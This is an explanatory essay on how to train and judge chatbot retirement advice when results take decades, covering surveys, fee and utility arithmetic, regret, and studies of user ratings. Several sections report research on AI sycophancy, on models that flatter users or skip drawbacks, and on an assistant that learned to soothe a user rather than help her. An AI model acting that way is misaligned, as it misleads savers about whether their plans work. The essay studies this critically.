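# Training and evaluating AI advice on retirement saving when outcomes take decades to appear

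## Why retirement advice is hard to check

Many people now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT how much to save for retirement, what to invest in, when they can stop working and how fast they can spend their savings after that. Training the large language models (LLMs) behind these chatbots to answer well, or judging whether they do, requires a way to tell good answers from bad ones. The most direct evidence is how the saver's life turns out, which isn't known until decades after the chatbot replies.

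CBS News' *More people are using AI for retirement planning* illustrates the problem with a hypothetical single woman of 50 who earns $70,000 a year. She has about $185,000 in savings, mostly in funds that track the S&P 500 index of large US companies, and contributes 12 percent of her income. At 67 she will receive about $2,400 a month from Social Security, the US state pension. Reporters asked three chatbots whether she could retire comfortably at 65. Claude and ChatGPT answered that she could, though it would be tight. Perplexity answered that she probably could not, unless she cut her spending substantially or earned more. When the reporters asked about assumptions, they learned that the chatbots had planned for her to live to 90 and had left out long-term care and the details of tax. Claude then changed its assessment from "tight but doable" to "meaningfully underfunded without course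 correction".

Anyone judging which answer was right would need to know what her investments will earn. If her pay keeps up with prices and her savings grow by 3 percent a year after inflation, she will have about $444,000 in today's money at 65. At 7 percent, she will have about $722,000. The judge would also need to know whether she keeps her job until then, whether she needs years of nursing care, whether Congress lets Social Security benefits fall, and when she dies. If she is 50 in 2026 and lives to 90, some of this won't be known until 2066. Even a complete record of her life wouldn't show how she would have fared on different advice, and judging the advice she got requires that comparison.

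### How many people ask, and about what

*AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) estimates that around half of US and UK adults use LLMs for financial guidance, based on two surveys from 2025. In the United States, 51 percent of the 4,000 consumers in J.D. Power's *As More U.S. Consumers Struggle with Rising Prices* had used an AI tool for financial advice or information in the past three months. In Britain, 56 percent of adults surveyed by Lloyds Banking Group said they had used AI to help manage their money in the past year, according to the bank's announcement in FF News' *Brits Bank on Tech*.

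The share of US adults who ask AI for financial advice is probably below half. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) reports that 51 percent of US adults do not use chatbots at all, so nearly every user would have to ask about money for the share to be about half. The estimate of half may be too high because only AI users were asked. In the slides in J.D. Power's *How Consumers Are Leveraging AI in Financial Services* (2025), only 51 percent of consumers used AI tools for anything, yet only 27 percent said they never use them for banking and financial services. Both numbers can be right only if the second question went to AI users alone. J.D. Power does not state who answered the question about financial advice, but if only AI users did, the share among all consumers falls to about a quarter.

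Other surveys have broadly similar results. Verasight's *Three-quarters of Americans haven't used AI to manage money or investments* (2026) found that 25 percent had. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, from Gallup, reports that three-quarters of US adults had sought financial guidance in the past year and that 18 percent of those had used AI, or about 14 percent of all adults. The British figures differ even more. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, commissioned a survey of 5,026 people in April 2026, and its *AI Consumer Research* reports that 16 percent currently use AI for personal finance tasks. Part of the gap between this figure and Lloyds's may come from the wording, since Lloyds counted any use within a year. By any of these counts, the number of people is large. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says more than 200 million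 users a month ask financial questions (Quartz, 2026).

Much of what people ask AI about money concerns the near future, such as budgets and credit cards, but long-run questions are common too. Among the topics users named to J.D. Power, saving strategies came first at 45 percent, with investing at 36 percent and retirement planning at 22 percent. In the Lloyds survey, 39 percent of those who used AI for money had asked about future planning, including pensions. People seem more willing to let AI do calculations than make decisions. *Expert-backed AI earns pension savers' trust* (Herrero-Bullich, 2026) describes a YouGov survey for the pension provider Scottish Widows, in which 37 percent of UK adults were open to using AI to calculate how much they need for retirement. Only 10 percent of retirees would be comfortable with AI suggesting how best to withdraw the money.

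### Retirement accounts and how chatbots learn

Much retirement saving happens through an employer. In a workplace retirement account (usually a 401(k) in the United States, a workplace pension in Britain), part of each pay cheque goes straight into an account in the employee's name, generally with a tax advantage and limits on early withdrawal. The contribution rate is the percentage of pay that goes in. The equity share is the fraction of a person's financial wealth held in stocks (equities). Stocks have tended to earn more than bonds or cash over long periods, but also to swing more from year to year.

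Many employers add money when an employee contributes, which is called the employer match. Suppose a company adds 50 cents for every dollar an employee puts in, up to 6 percent of pay. Someone earning $70,000 who contributes 6 percent puts in $4,200 and receives another $2,100. Choukhmane and colleagues cite research showing that people do not take full advantage of such matches. But an employee may have to stay for some time before the match vests, meaning it becomes theirs to keep. If vesting takes three years and the employee leaves after two, the employer takes its money back. The advice "contribute enough to get the full match" is therefore worth less to someone about to change jobs, and a chatbot may have no information about the upcoming change.

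The target outcome is what the advice should ultimately improve, in this case a person's well-being over their whole life. A proxy is a quantity measured early and used in its place, such as this year's contribution rate. A higher rate often helps, but a family that reaches it by running up credit card debt may be worse off.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, including much writing about personal finance. They then adjust it to give useful replies, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read two or more replies to the same question and mark which they prefer, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. The language model then produces many replies, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards replies that score well. In the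 ordinary form of RLHF, raters don't see what happens to people who follow the advice.

So nothing in the procedure is directly designed to produce a good retirement. By contrast, designers built robo-advisors, the automated services that manage a portfolio for a fee, to improve households' financial decisions. In *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026), Tim de Silva, an economist who co-wrote *AI Financial Advice*, says it is "not at all obvious" that LLMs would give good financial advice, because their training has nothing to do with that objective. The advice may still be good, since models learn from text that contains plenty of sound guidance, but a high score from raters does not establish that it is.

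### Delay, confounding, luck and replacement

The most obvious obstacle is delay. A 25-year-old who asks about a contribution rate today may retire around 2066 and live for another 25 years. People do discover some bad advice quickly. In a 2025 survey by Pearl.com, which runs a professional services platform, 19 percent of 2,000 US adults said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice (cited in PBS News' *When managing your money*, 2026). People can notice and report a loss like that. But for years the only visible effect of saving too little is a larger pay cheque, so feedback developers collect soon after the reply will tend to miss the problem.

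Waiting for outcomes would not be enough, because a third factor can influence both the advice a person gets and how that person fares. This is called confounding, and it means that a correlation between the two does not show cause. Kemp's figures include an example. Gallup sorted adults by how well their finances support the life they want. Among the "financially fulfilled" who had sought guidance, 60 percent had worked with a professional adviser and 15 percent had used AI. Among the "financially stressed" the shares were 14 and 21 percent. People with money can afford advisers, and people in trouble may turn to whatever is free. That explanation is at least as likely as advisers making people secure and chatbots making them anxious. Kemp also warns against treating fulfilment as simply a product of having an adviser.

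The advice also varies with the person who asks. Blumberg reports that people with low financial literacy wrote prompts with less information about their situation and got less personalised answers. Those same people might have saved less whatever a chatbot told them. People also choose whether to act on the advice. Of the people in the FCA survey who used AI when investing, 18 percent followed its suggestion, while 78 percent compared it with other information. A later comparison of followers with non-followers would therefore compare two groups who chose differently. Researchers can remove much of this problem by assigning advice at random, but a trial that measures life in retirement still takes decades.

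Even in a perfect trial with one participant, luck would affect the outcome. A saver who follows a sensible plan may have $700,000 just before retirement, with 60 percent of it in stocks, and lose $126,000 if stocks then fall by 30 percent. Another may put everything into the shares of one company against all advice and retire rich. The usual remedy is to average over many people, which works for misfortunes that affect people separately, such as illness or job loss. It works much less well for stock market risk, because savers of the same generation live through the same market. A million people who raised their share of stocks in the same year provide something closer to one independent observation than to a million.

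By the time outcomes arrive, the model that gave the advice will have been out of use for years. Choukhmane and colleagues chose GPT-5.2 because it was OpenAI's latest model when they ran their analysis, but the July 2026 version of their paper already includes a check on a newer one, GPT-5.6 Terra. The main results were similar for both, which suggests that findings about one model can carry over to the next. The researchers caution, however, that future models may give different advice. A saver who consults a chatbot every year will also have taken advice from dozens of models by retirement, and nobody will be able to tell from the final balance which of them helped.

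### A one-point fee over forty years

Investment fees show how a difference can be nearly invisible at the start and large at the end. Suppose a saver puts $6,000 into an account at the end of each year for 40 years. With a yearly deposit *D*, a return *r* and *n* years, the final balance is

*D* × ((1 + *r*)^*n* − 1) / *r*

At 5 percent a year, this comes to about $725,000. If a chatbot recommends a fund with the same investments but a fee one percentage point higher, the saver earns 4 percent and ends up with about $570,000, or 21 percent less.

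| Years of saving | Balance at 5% | Balance at 4% | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $75,500 | $72,000 | 5% |
| 20 | $198,400 | $178,700 | 10% |
| 30 | $398,600 | $336,500 | 16% |
| 40 | $724,800 | $570,200 | 21% |

In its first year in the account, the first $6,000 earns $300 at the lower fee and $240 at the higher one, a difference of $60. A 15 percent rise or fall in stock prices, which is not unusual within a year, changes the value of the same $6,000 by $900.

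A longer record of the account's returns helps little. If a stock fund's yearly return has a standard deviation (its typical distance from the average) of about 15 percentage points, and the years are independent, then the average return over *n* years is uncertain by about 15/√*n* points. A one-point gap would be twice as large as that uncertainty only after 900 years, when √*n* reaches 30.

Advice about fund fees is easy to check without waiting for the outcome, because funds publish their fees. If two funds have the same holdings, their returns differ each year by the difference in their fees, whatever the market does, so a side-by-side comparison shows which is better. There is no published number to look up for how much of her pay a 30-year-old should save, what equity share suits a man with an insecure job, or how fast a widow of 70 can spend her savings. The difference between a better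 and a worse answer to these questions can take just as long to appear as the effect of a fee.

### Four substitutes for the missing outcome

Because retirement outcomes take decades to appear, developers and researchers have to judge advice by something else. User ratings are the easiest measure to collect and arrive within seconds, but they record people's first impressions, before anyone has seen how the advice turns out. Anthropic, which makes Claude, studied a million conversations from March and April 2026 to see what personal guidance people seek, and said that how to measure good guidance was still an open question.

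Early measures, such as the contribution rate or the account balance a year later, at least record what people did. But a gain in the first year may fade or be offset by losses elsewhere. Economists have measured this gap between early and overall gains for automatic enrolment, under which employees contribute unless they opt out.

An expert can judge an answer as soon as it is written and spot a wrong tax rule or a missing question about debt, but experts also disagree with each other. Laurence Kotlikoff, an economist at Boston University, told CBS News that a plan should run to the longest life a person might have. Conventional planners, and the chatbots that learned from them, use average life expectancy. Kotlikoff has a competing planning tool, MaxiFi, but the disagreement is substantive, because a plan that lasts to 100 requires a woman of 50 to spend less in every year before then.

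The remaining substitute is to simulate thousands of possible working lives and market histories, apply the advice in each, and record what happens, as Choukhmane and colleagues did with GPT-5.2's advice. This takes hours or days instead of decades, and it includes unlucky outcomes as well as lucky ones. The results depend on what the programmers assume about pay, investment returns and death, and on how they score a life in which someone spent freely at 40 and ran short at 85.

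## Deciding what good advice should achieve

Developers have to decide what they want to measure before they can choose among these substitutes. The contribution rate, for example, is a better guide to how much money a person will have at 65 than to how well they will live over a lifetime. Developers who train a chatbot to raise the contribution rate make higher contributions the goal, whether they mean to or not.

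Whether people seem to be saving enough now also depends on the target chosen. *Saving Regret* (Börsch-Supan, Bucher-Koenen and colleagues, 2020) cites research estimating that 80 percent of US households save at least as much as a life-cycle model would predict. A life-cycle model is an economic model of earning, spending, saving and investing under uncertainty, from first job to death. The paper also cites a separate estimate that 75 percent of retirees have enough money to last the rest of their lives with some left over. Yet in the paper's own survey of Americans aged 60 to 79, 58.5 percent wished, looking back, that they had saved more. A chatbot that told everyone to save more would therefore be giving most people advice they need if the goal is to avoid regret, but not if the goal is to match the life-cycle model.

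### Wealth at 65 and not running out

Wealth at 65 is simple to measure, but judging advice by it means treating every dollar saved as a gain, wherever the dollar came from. Choukhmane and Palmer (2025), in *The Effect of Increasing Retirement Saving on Consumption, Balance Sheets, and Welfare*, studied UK workers in 2018 and 2019, when the government raised minimum pension contributions from 2 to 8 percent of salary. For every £1 drop in take-home pay, workers cut their spending by 34 pence and covered the rest by running down bank deposits and borrowing more on credit cards. Much of the growth in their pensions therefore came from existing savings and new debt, and Choukhmane and Palmer conclude that retirement balances are a poor guide to whether people are better off.

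Not running out of money is closer to what retirees worry about, but it is a pass-or-fail test that a retiree can pass by living on very little. Running out at 94 counts as the same failure as running out at 74. The test also cannot rank two plans that both last, even if one required much greater sacrifices at 40.

### Lifetime utility

Economists usually score a whole life instead. They convert each year's spending into a level of well-being with a utility function and add up the years, giving less weight to years that are far away or that the person may not live to see:

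*U* = Σ *β*^*t* × *s*_*t* × *u*(*c*_*t*)

Here *c*_*t* is spending *t* years from now, *u* is the utility function, and *s*_*t* is the probability that the person is still alive then. The discount factor *β* is the weight the person gives to next year's well-being relative to this year's.

One simple utility function is *u*(*c*) = −1/*c*, where *c* is yearly spending. Its scores are always negative, and a score closer to zero is better. With this function, extra money matters less to people who already spend more. Another $1,000 a year is worth about four times as much to someone who spends $30,000 as to someone who spends $60,000.

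Suppose a saver can choose among three plans, each with one level of yearly spending during work and another in retirement. Plans with more saving allow more total spending, because savings earn a return.

| Plan | Spending in work ($000) | Spending in retirement ($000) | Score with equal weights | Score with weight 0.7 on retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 30 | −0.0533 | −0.0433 |
| B | 42 | 40 | −0.0488 | −0.0413 |
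| C | 30 | 60 | −0.0500 | −0.0450 |

The order is B, C, A if work and retirement count equally, and B, A, C if retirement counts for only 0.7 as much as work. A weight of 0.7 does not require much impatience, since an annual discount factor of about 0.988 produces it over 30 years.

Moving from plan A to plan B raises both retirement wealth and lifetime utility. Moving from B to C always raises wealth further but lowers utility. Training a chatbot to increase retirement wealth would therefore improve its advice until it recommends B, then make the advice worse as it shifts toward C.

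A is the best plan if retirement counts for less than about 0.46 times as much as work, and C is the best if it counts for more than about 1.14 times as much. Between those limits B is best, so a developer can recommend it without knowing the exact weight. Without B, the choice between A and C would depend on whether the weight was above or below 0.8, and reasonable people could disagree about that. GPT-5.2 may give retirement too much weight, since Choukhmane and colleagues could reproduce its advice with a standard life-cycle model only by assuming an unrealistically high discount factor.

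### The saver's own later judgment

Asking people what they wish they had done avoids the need for a utility function. Börsch-Supan and colleagues asked respondents to imagine redoing their spending and saving since about age 45. At first, 63.6 percent said they would have spent less and saved more. When asked what they would have cut, 8 percent of that group took their answer back, leaving 58.5 percent. Half of the respondents saw a version of the question without a reminder that saving more means spending less, which raised the share expressing regret by 5.7 percentage points.

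Luck had a much larger effect than wording. Among people who had suffered only bad financial surprises, such as unemployment or divorce, 73.4 percent regretted not saving more, compared with 36.2 percent of those who had only good surprises, such as an inheritance. Some of the unlucky may have saved a sensible amount given what they knew at 45.

Regret also depends on what people know when they answer. In *Financial Regret at Older Ages and Longevity Awareness*, Hurwitz and Mitchell (2023) randomly assigned Americans over 50 to different versions of a survey, one of which included the chance that someone of their age and sex would live many more years. In the published version of the study, Hurwitz and Mitchell (2025) report that this information raised regret about not having a guaranteed lifetime income by 43 percent, although it did not change the respondents' finances.

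Saving regret is better used as a reason to investigate than as a training target, because training a chatbot to minimise it would probably push the chatbot towards plan C. Only 1.7 percent of the people Börsch-Supan and colleagues surveyed wished they had saved less. At 70, people still feel the lack of money they didn't save, but the benefit of what they spent at 45 is in the past.

### Present bias and whose preferences count

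People can give less weight to retirement because they are impatient or because they doubt they will live to 90. They can also have present bias, which is extra weight on the present that leads people to depart from their own earlier plans. Börsch-Supan and colleagues represent it with another factor, *δ*, between 0 and 1. It reduces the weight of every future year but leaves the current one alone:

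*U* = *u*(*c*_0) + *δ* × Σ *β*^*t* × *s*_*t* × *u*(*c*_*t*), adding up from next year onwards

A student with a *δ* of 0.4 might otherwise care equally about work and retirement. While both are in the future, *δ* reduces both by the same proportion, so she plans on B. When she starts work, her working life becomes the present. Retirement now counts for 0.4 as much, so A scores best, even though she has learned nothing new about her pay or health. Treating a whole career as "the present" is an exaggeration, but people can make the same switch one month at a time by postponing the higher contribution they meant to start.

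Choukhmane and Palmer estimate that about half of their UK sample has present bias. They infer this largely from people who keep paying into a pension while carrying credit card debt. Without present bias, their model can explain why people do both for a short period, but not over six years.

The saver at work therefore prefers A, although she preferred B as a student, and at 70 she may wish she had chosen C. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) considers which preferences an AI system should serve when a person's preferences change. In one example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Developers had trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it had learned that soothing her worries about health worked better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up approving of the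 result. A retirement chatbot trained on how satisfied people are at 70 could likewise score well by persuading them to expect little.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed weighting the values of a person's past, present and expected future selves. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites this proposal and points out that a system that learns only from a user's past preferences gives the future selves no weight. Developers could instead try to estimate what users would want if they were better informed, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes this as only a partial solution. It would help a 30-year-old who underestimates how long she will live, but not one whose values change by 60. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences in the conversation, so asking users how much they care about retirement isn't neutral.

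A planner, such as a government or a chatbot's developer, may also apply its own weights. Choukhmane and Palmer model this by multiplying a saver's discount factor by 1 + *p*, where *p* measures how much more patient the planner is than the saver. If the saver gives retirement a weight of 0.7 and the planner thinks it should be 1, *p* is about 0.43. If *p* is zero, the planner accepts the saver's weights.

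### What economists do when choices conflict

Pension economists have faced a similar problem with defaults, the options that take effect if a person does nothing. Suppose an employer enrols an employee at a contribution rate of 3 percent and she keeps it, but she would also have kept a default of 6 percent. We cannot tell from her choices alone which rate is better for her.

Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015), in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, found that the best default was quite stable across several explanations of this behaviour, including procrastination, inattention and the effort of opting out. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, reached a less reassuring conclusion. They use "normative ambiguity" to mean uncertainty about whether a behaviour reflects what is good for a person or is a mistake.

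In their model, employees act as if leaving the default costs them an amount *γ*, so they opt out only if they would gain more than *γ*. A share *π* of this cost makes them worse off. If employees stay put because choosing a rate takes real effort, *π* is 1. If they never thought about the choice, *π* is 0, and if they overestimate the effort, it is between 0 and 1. Researchers can estimate *γ* from employees' choices, but not *π*.

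Goldin and Reck applied the model to a US firm that matched half of employees' contributions up to 6 percent of pay. They estimated that opting out had an average as-if cost of $2,028 for someone on the median salary of $40,000. Among defaults from 0 to 15 percent, 6 percent was best for every value of *π*, which agrees with Bernheim and colleagues. Goldin and Reck also considered making every employee choose a contribution rate. This was better than the 6 percent default if the real cost of opting out was below 8 percent of the as-if cost, or about $162, and worse if it was above that.

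At $19 an hour, $162 is more than eight hours' pay. Goldin and Reck suspect that choosing a rate takes less time than that, which favours making people choose. But if they are wrong, forcing a choice is the more expensive mistake. Compared with giving everyone their preferred rate at no cost, forcing a choice costs employees between nothing and 4.4 percent of a year's pay, depending on *π*, while the 6 percent default costs them 0.4 to 0.5 percent whatever *π* is. The case for forcing a choice also assumes that people choose well. If they would save about 7 percent too little on average, the default is better even when opting out costs nothing.

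A chatbot's developers face a similar decision. They can train it to name a contribution rate, which many users may simply accept, or to take users through the choice. Present bias supports some paternalism, since a planner who steers the working saver from A back to B helps her do what she had planned. Another reason for paternalism is that taxpayers may have to support people who save too little.

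However, an outsider can easily mistake a good reason to spend now, such as young children or a short life expectancy, for present bias. Börsch-Supan and colleagues also found that self-described procrastinators regretted their saving decisions about as often as others. This weakens the argument that widespread regret proves a widespread lack of self-control, although self-descriptions are a rough measure of procrastination.

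A reasonable compromise is to use the weights people give to different years when all of those years are still ahead of them. This removes present bias without replacing the user's patience with the developer's. If a user's current choice conflicts with their earlier plan, the chatbot can point this out and leave the decision to them.

### Good decisions and good results

Even with the right weights, good advice sometimes turns out badly, and people find it hard to judge the advice separately from the result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life but kills 8 percent of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when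 he died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and again found that results influenced the ratings.

US regulators judge human brokers by the decision rather than the outcome. The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Regulation Best Interest* (2019) requires a broker to act in the customer's best interest "at the time the recommendation is made". In its explanation, quoted in National Law Review's *Regulation Best Interest*, the commission added "and not in hindsight".

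The distinction matters even more in training. Suppose one investment plan guarantees a retiree $40,000 a year, while another has a 60 percent chance of giving $60,000 and a 40 percent chance of giving $20,000. With *u*(*c*) = −1/*c* and *c* in thousands of dollars, the guaranteed plan scores −0.025 and the gamble scores −0.030, so the guaranteed plan is the better advice. But a rater who sees the outcomes will find that the gamble did better six times out of ten. If developers train a reward model on these comparisons, it will learn to score the gamble higher, and more comparisons will reinforce this.

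In a single case, then, the only sound training standard is how good the decision was, given what the chatbot knew or could have found out by asking. With many similar cases, developers can use results to average well-being across all of them, which gives the right answer here because each loser loses three times as much well-being as each winner gains. They can also use results to correct their probabilities. If the gamble paid off in only 30 percent of thousands of independent cases, the 60 percent estimate was wrong, but one bad result is hardly any evidence of that.

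### Writing the target down

A written target should be precise enough that two people using it would give the same advice the same score. It should name the outcome, such as yearly spending from now until death, and the function that converts spending into well-being. It should also give the weights, including the discount factor and the chances of survival, and state whether they allow for present bias. Developers who are unsure of the weights can test a range and check whether the best advice changes. For example, Plan B is best for any weight on retirement from 0.7 to 1.

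Developers need to be equally explicit about how they treat risk. The gamble above pays $44,000 on average, so a developer who averaged dollars would recommend it over the certain $40,000, but one who averaged −1/*c* would not.

Finally, the target needs side conditions for harms that the score may not reflect, such as high-cost debt or having no cash for emergencies. These conditions need careful wording. Someone who owes $1,000 on a credit card at 20 percent interest and puts $1,000 into a pension earning 5 percent is $150 worse off after a year than if they had paid off the card. But with a 50 percent employer match that later vests, the $1,000 becomes $1,500 immediately, so contributing is better at first. Under a flat rule against saving while in debt, the saver would lose the match. A rule that always put the match first would also be wrong, because if the card stayed unpaid for a little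 over three years, the interest would cancel the whole advantage.

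## What user ratings measure

Someone who asks whether to pay off a credit card or collect an employer match will usually rate the answer before the card charges more interest or the match vests. She already knows whether the chatbot answered her question politely, whether she understood the explanation and whether it used the right salary and debts. She does not yet know how the advice will affect her finances, and unless she can check the arithmetic and tax rules herself, she can judge this only by how convincing the advice sounds.

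Her rating therefore combines what she has observed with a guess about the future. Suppose two replies are equally clear and polite, but one recommends saving 6 percent of pay and the other 12 percent. If users rate them differently, it is because they prefer one number, and many may prefer 6 percent, which leaves them more to spend this month.

User ratings suggest that the consequences of advice affect ratings only once people have noticed them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) classified more than 500,000 interactions that users of Claude had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations that could have given them false beliefs or led them to hand personal decisions to the chatbot. In a small number of conversations, the harm seemed to have happened already. Thumbs-up rates were well below average when users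 had acted on Claude's suggestions in ways that did not fit their own values, which they often said they regretted, but were still above average when users had adopted a false belief. A saver who wrongly believes she is on track for retirement is in the same position as the users with false beliefs, and she may not discover her mistake for 30 years.

### Can users tell good financial advice from bad?

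Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* They recruited 64 people at a university and analysed the results of 60. Each participant played an investor described in a short text, such as a cautious one who wants regular dividends. A chatbot built on Llama-3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, interviewed the participants about their preferences and discussed four stocks with them. The participants then ranked the stocks and rated the chatbot.

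A financial expert had already scored how well each stock suited each investor, so the researchers could measure how closely a participant's ranking agreed with the expert's. On this measure, 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order, and a value near 0 no relation. Every participant tried two versions of the chatbot. One group compared a version that used the interview with one that had no access to it, and the other group compared versions with different personalities.

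| Version of the chatbot | Agreement with expert | Willing to use it (1–7) | Satisfaction (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the interview | 0.11 | 5.31 | 5.35 |
| With the interview | 0.31 | 5.48 | 5.69 |
| Conscientious | 0.26 | 4.89 | 5.27 |
| Extroverted | 0.12 | 5.46 | 5.58 |

Participants felt about equally well understood whether the chatbot had access to their interview (5.72) or not (5.76). Of the seven ratings, only the one for providing financial knowledge was clearly higher for the better adviser.

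In the comparison of personalities, people rated the worse adviser higher. The extroverted version used more positive language and tended to skip serious drawbacks, while the conscientious one expressed more doubt. People were more willing to use the extroverted version, although their rankings matched the expert's less closely after they talked to it.

These groups are small, and the gap in agreement between the two personalities could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger that using the interview helped, at least for participants whose preferences the chatbot had recorded mostly correctly. Their agreement score was 0.48, significantly above the 0.11 without the interview. They were also somewhat more satisfied (5.81 against 5.43), so ratings may reflect quality slightly, but a sample of about 30 is too small to confirm this.

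A company with millions of ratings could detect such small differences. But it would also detect users' preference for a cheerful adviser, and collecting more ratings would only make the company more certain of that preference. In an experiment described later, training a model on users' ratings reduced how much it actually benefited them.

### Agreement and approval

Many savers ask about a plan they already have. If a man of 57 says he wants to retire next year on $300,000, the most useful reply may be one he doesn't want to hear. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much.

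*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how common sycophancy is in personal advice. Across 11 models, the AI endorsed users' past or planned actions 49 percent more often than humans did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every selected post, but the models took the writer's side in 51 percent of cases.

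The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Those who talked to the agreeable chatbot were more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and about 10 percent less willing to apologise or make amends. Across the experiments, participants rated the agreeable replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. In the two experiments that did not vary whether the reply seemed to come from a person, they also rated themselves about 13 percent more likely to return to the agreeable adviser. According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, participants considered both kinds of AI equally objective.

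The researchers compared approval only with disapproval, leaving out a neutral version because people often read neutral replies as approval. Part of the preference may therefore be a dislike of criticism. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly to agreeable, neutral and challenging versions of a chatbot, without labels. The agreeable version was the one that 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with, and these people tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging version were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

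Users may not always want more agreement. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared a model's ordinary behaviour with two sycophantic versions and an "objective" one instructed to put accuracy first. On a test in which a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version was right 81.9 percent of the time, the ordinary one 59.6 percent and the most sycophantic one 8.7 percent. In two studies with about 400 people, users found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, but they did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. The accuracy scores come from the simulated test, whereas the conversations people rated were about policy debates and email drafts.

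*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) offers the best evidence that sycophancy may do less damage than people fear. The researchers gave 1,510 Americans a selection from 30 decision tasks, including saving and investing, and asked which way they were leaning before some of them talked to a chatbot. About 62 percent of the considerations the chatbot raised supported the user's leaning. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chat. In tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot made people somewhat more accurate. When the researchers instructed it to be more sycophantic, users found it less useful and less enjoyable.

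So the greater risk of training a chatbot on ratings of its retirement advice is that it will avoid telling people that their plans won't work. Such training would not necessarily push it towards unlimited flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks do not test this risk of avoidance well. In the savings task, for example, participants divided $2 between an immediate payment and a payment a week later with 2 percent interest, and few people mind hearing that they have misjudged such a small decision.

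### Two weeks and a month later

Developers could ask users again after a short wait. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) did this in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, a trial for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. They had 2,302 UK adults talk for 20 minutes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the chatbot's instructions varied between groups. A ninth group, the control, talked about hobbies and interests.

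Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5 percent of the hobby group, which also received suggestions. Giving the chatbot personal details about the user raised the share from 73.6 to 77.7 percent. People did not seem to follow advice less when more was at stake.

The researchers combined ten questionnaires into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, the score had changed 0.09 points less favourably among people who discussed a problem than among those who discussed hobbies (95 percent interval 0.03 to 0.15). At the follow-up, the difference was 0.02 points (interval 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher). Most people had acted on the advice, but on average they were no better off than those who had talked about hobbies. Since everyone talked to a chatbot, the trial cannot show how either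 group would have fared without one.

Participants who followed the advice reported a larger improvement in well-being than those who didn't. But the same was true in the hobby group, and motivation to change may confound the comparison. Luettgau and colleagues also relied on participants to report whether they had followed the advice.

A follow-up of two or three weeks is long enough to learn whether people act on advice and to notice some early harm, but for retirement saving it can also make the wrong advice look better. Suppose a woman earning $70,000 a year needs to save more, and on a chatbot's advice she raises her contribution from 12 to 15 percent of pay. Three weeks later, her monthly pay is $175 lower before tax, and the benefit is decades away. If the chatbot had told her to cut her contribution by the same amount, she would have $175 more a month before tax and might well report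 feeling better.

Longer follow-ups can correct some first impressions. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 UK adults talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some versions of the chatbot were "relationship-seeking", meaning that they joked, expressed emotions and took a personal interest in the user, while others were cold and formal. The researchers controlled the chatbot's warmth by directly adjusting the model's internal activity, which was more precise than using written instructions.

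In the first conversation, users rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the month, users' mood after a conversation averaged 2.5 points better with the warm versions. At the end, there was no detectable difference in emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, interval −0.05 to 0.05) or in social health, which covered loneliness and social contact. Users of the warm versions were also sadder when conversations ended and more interested in AI companionship in the future. A developer who chose between the versions by first-day engagement or by mood would have picked the warm ones, despite no detectable lasting benefit to users' emotional or social health.

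Users did not rate the warm versions as more helpful, at the start or later, which suggests that a narrower question can avoid some of the problem. The wording of the question matters, though. In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users rated conversations with an agreeable chatbot as more helpful than those with a neutral one. In a separate experiment, they asked how much practical advice and how many new perspectives the chatbot had given, and the two versions scored about the same. People can find a conversation helpful because it comforted them, but they are less likely to count comfort as practical advice.

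### Asking users about what they know

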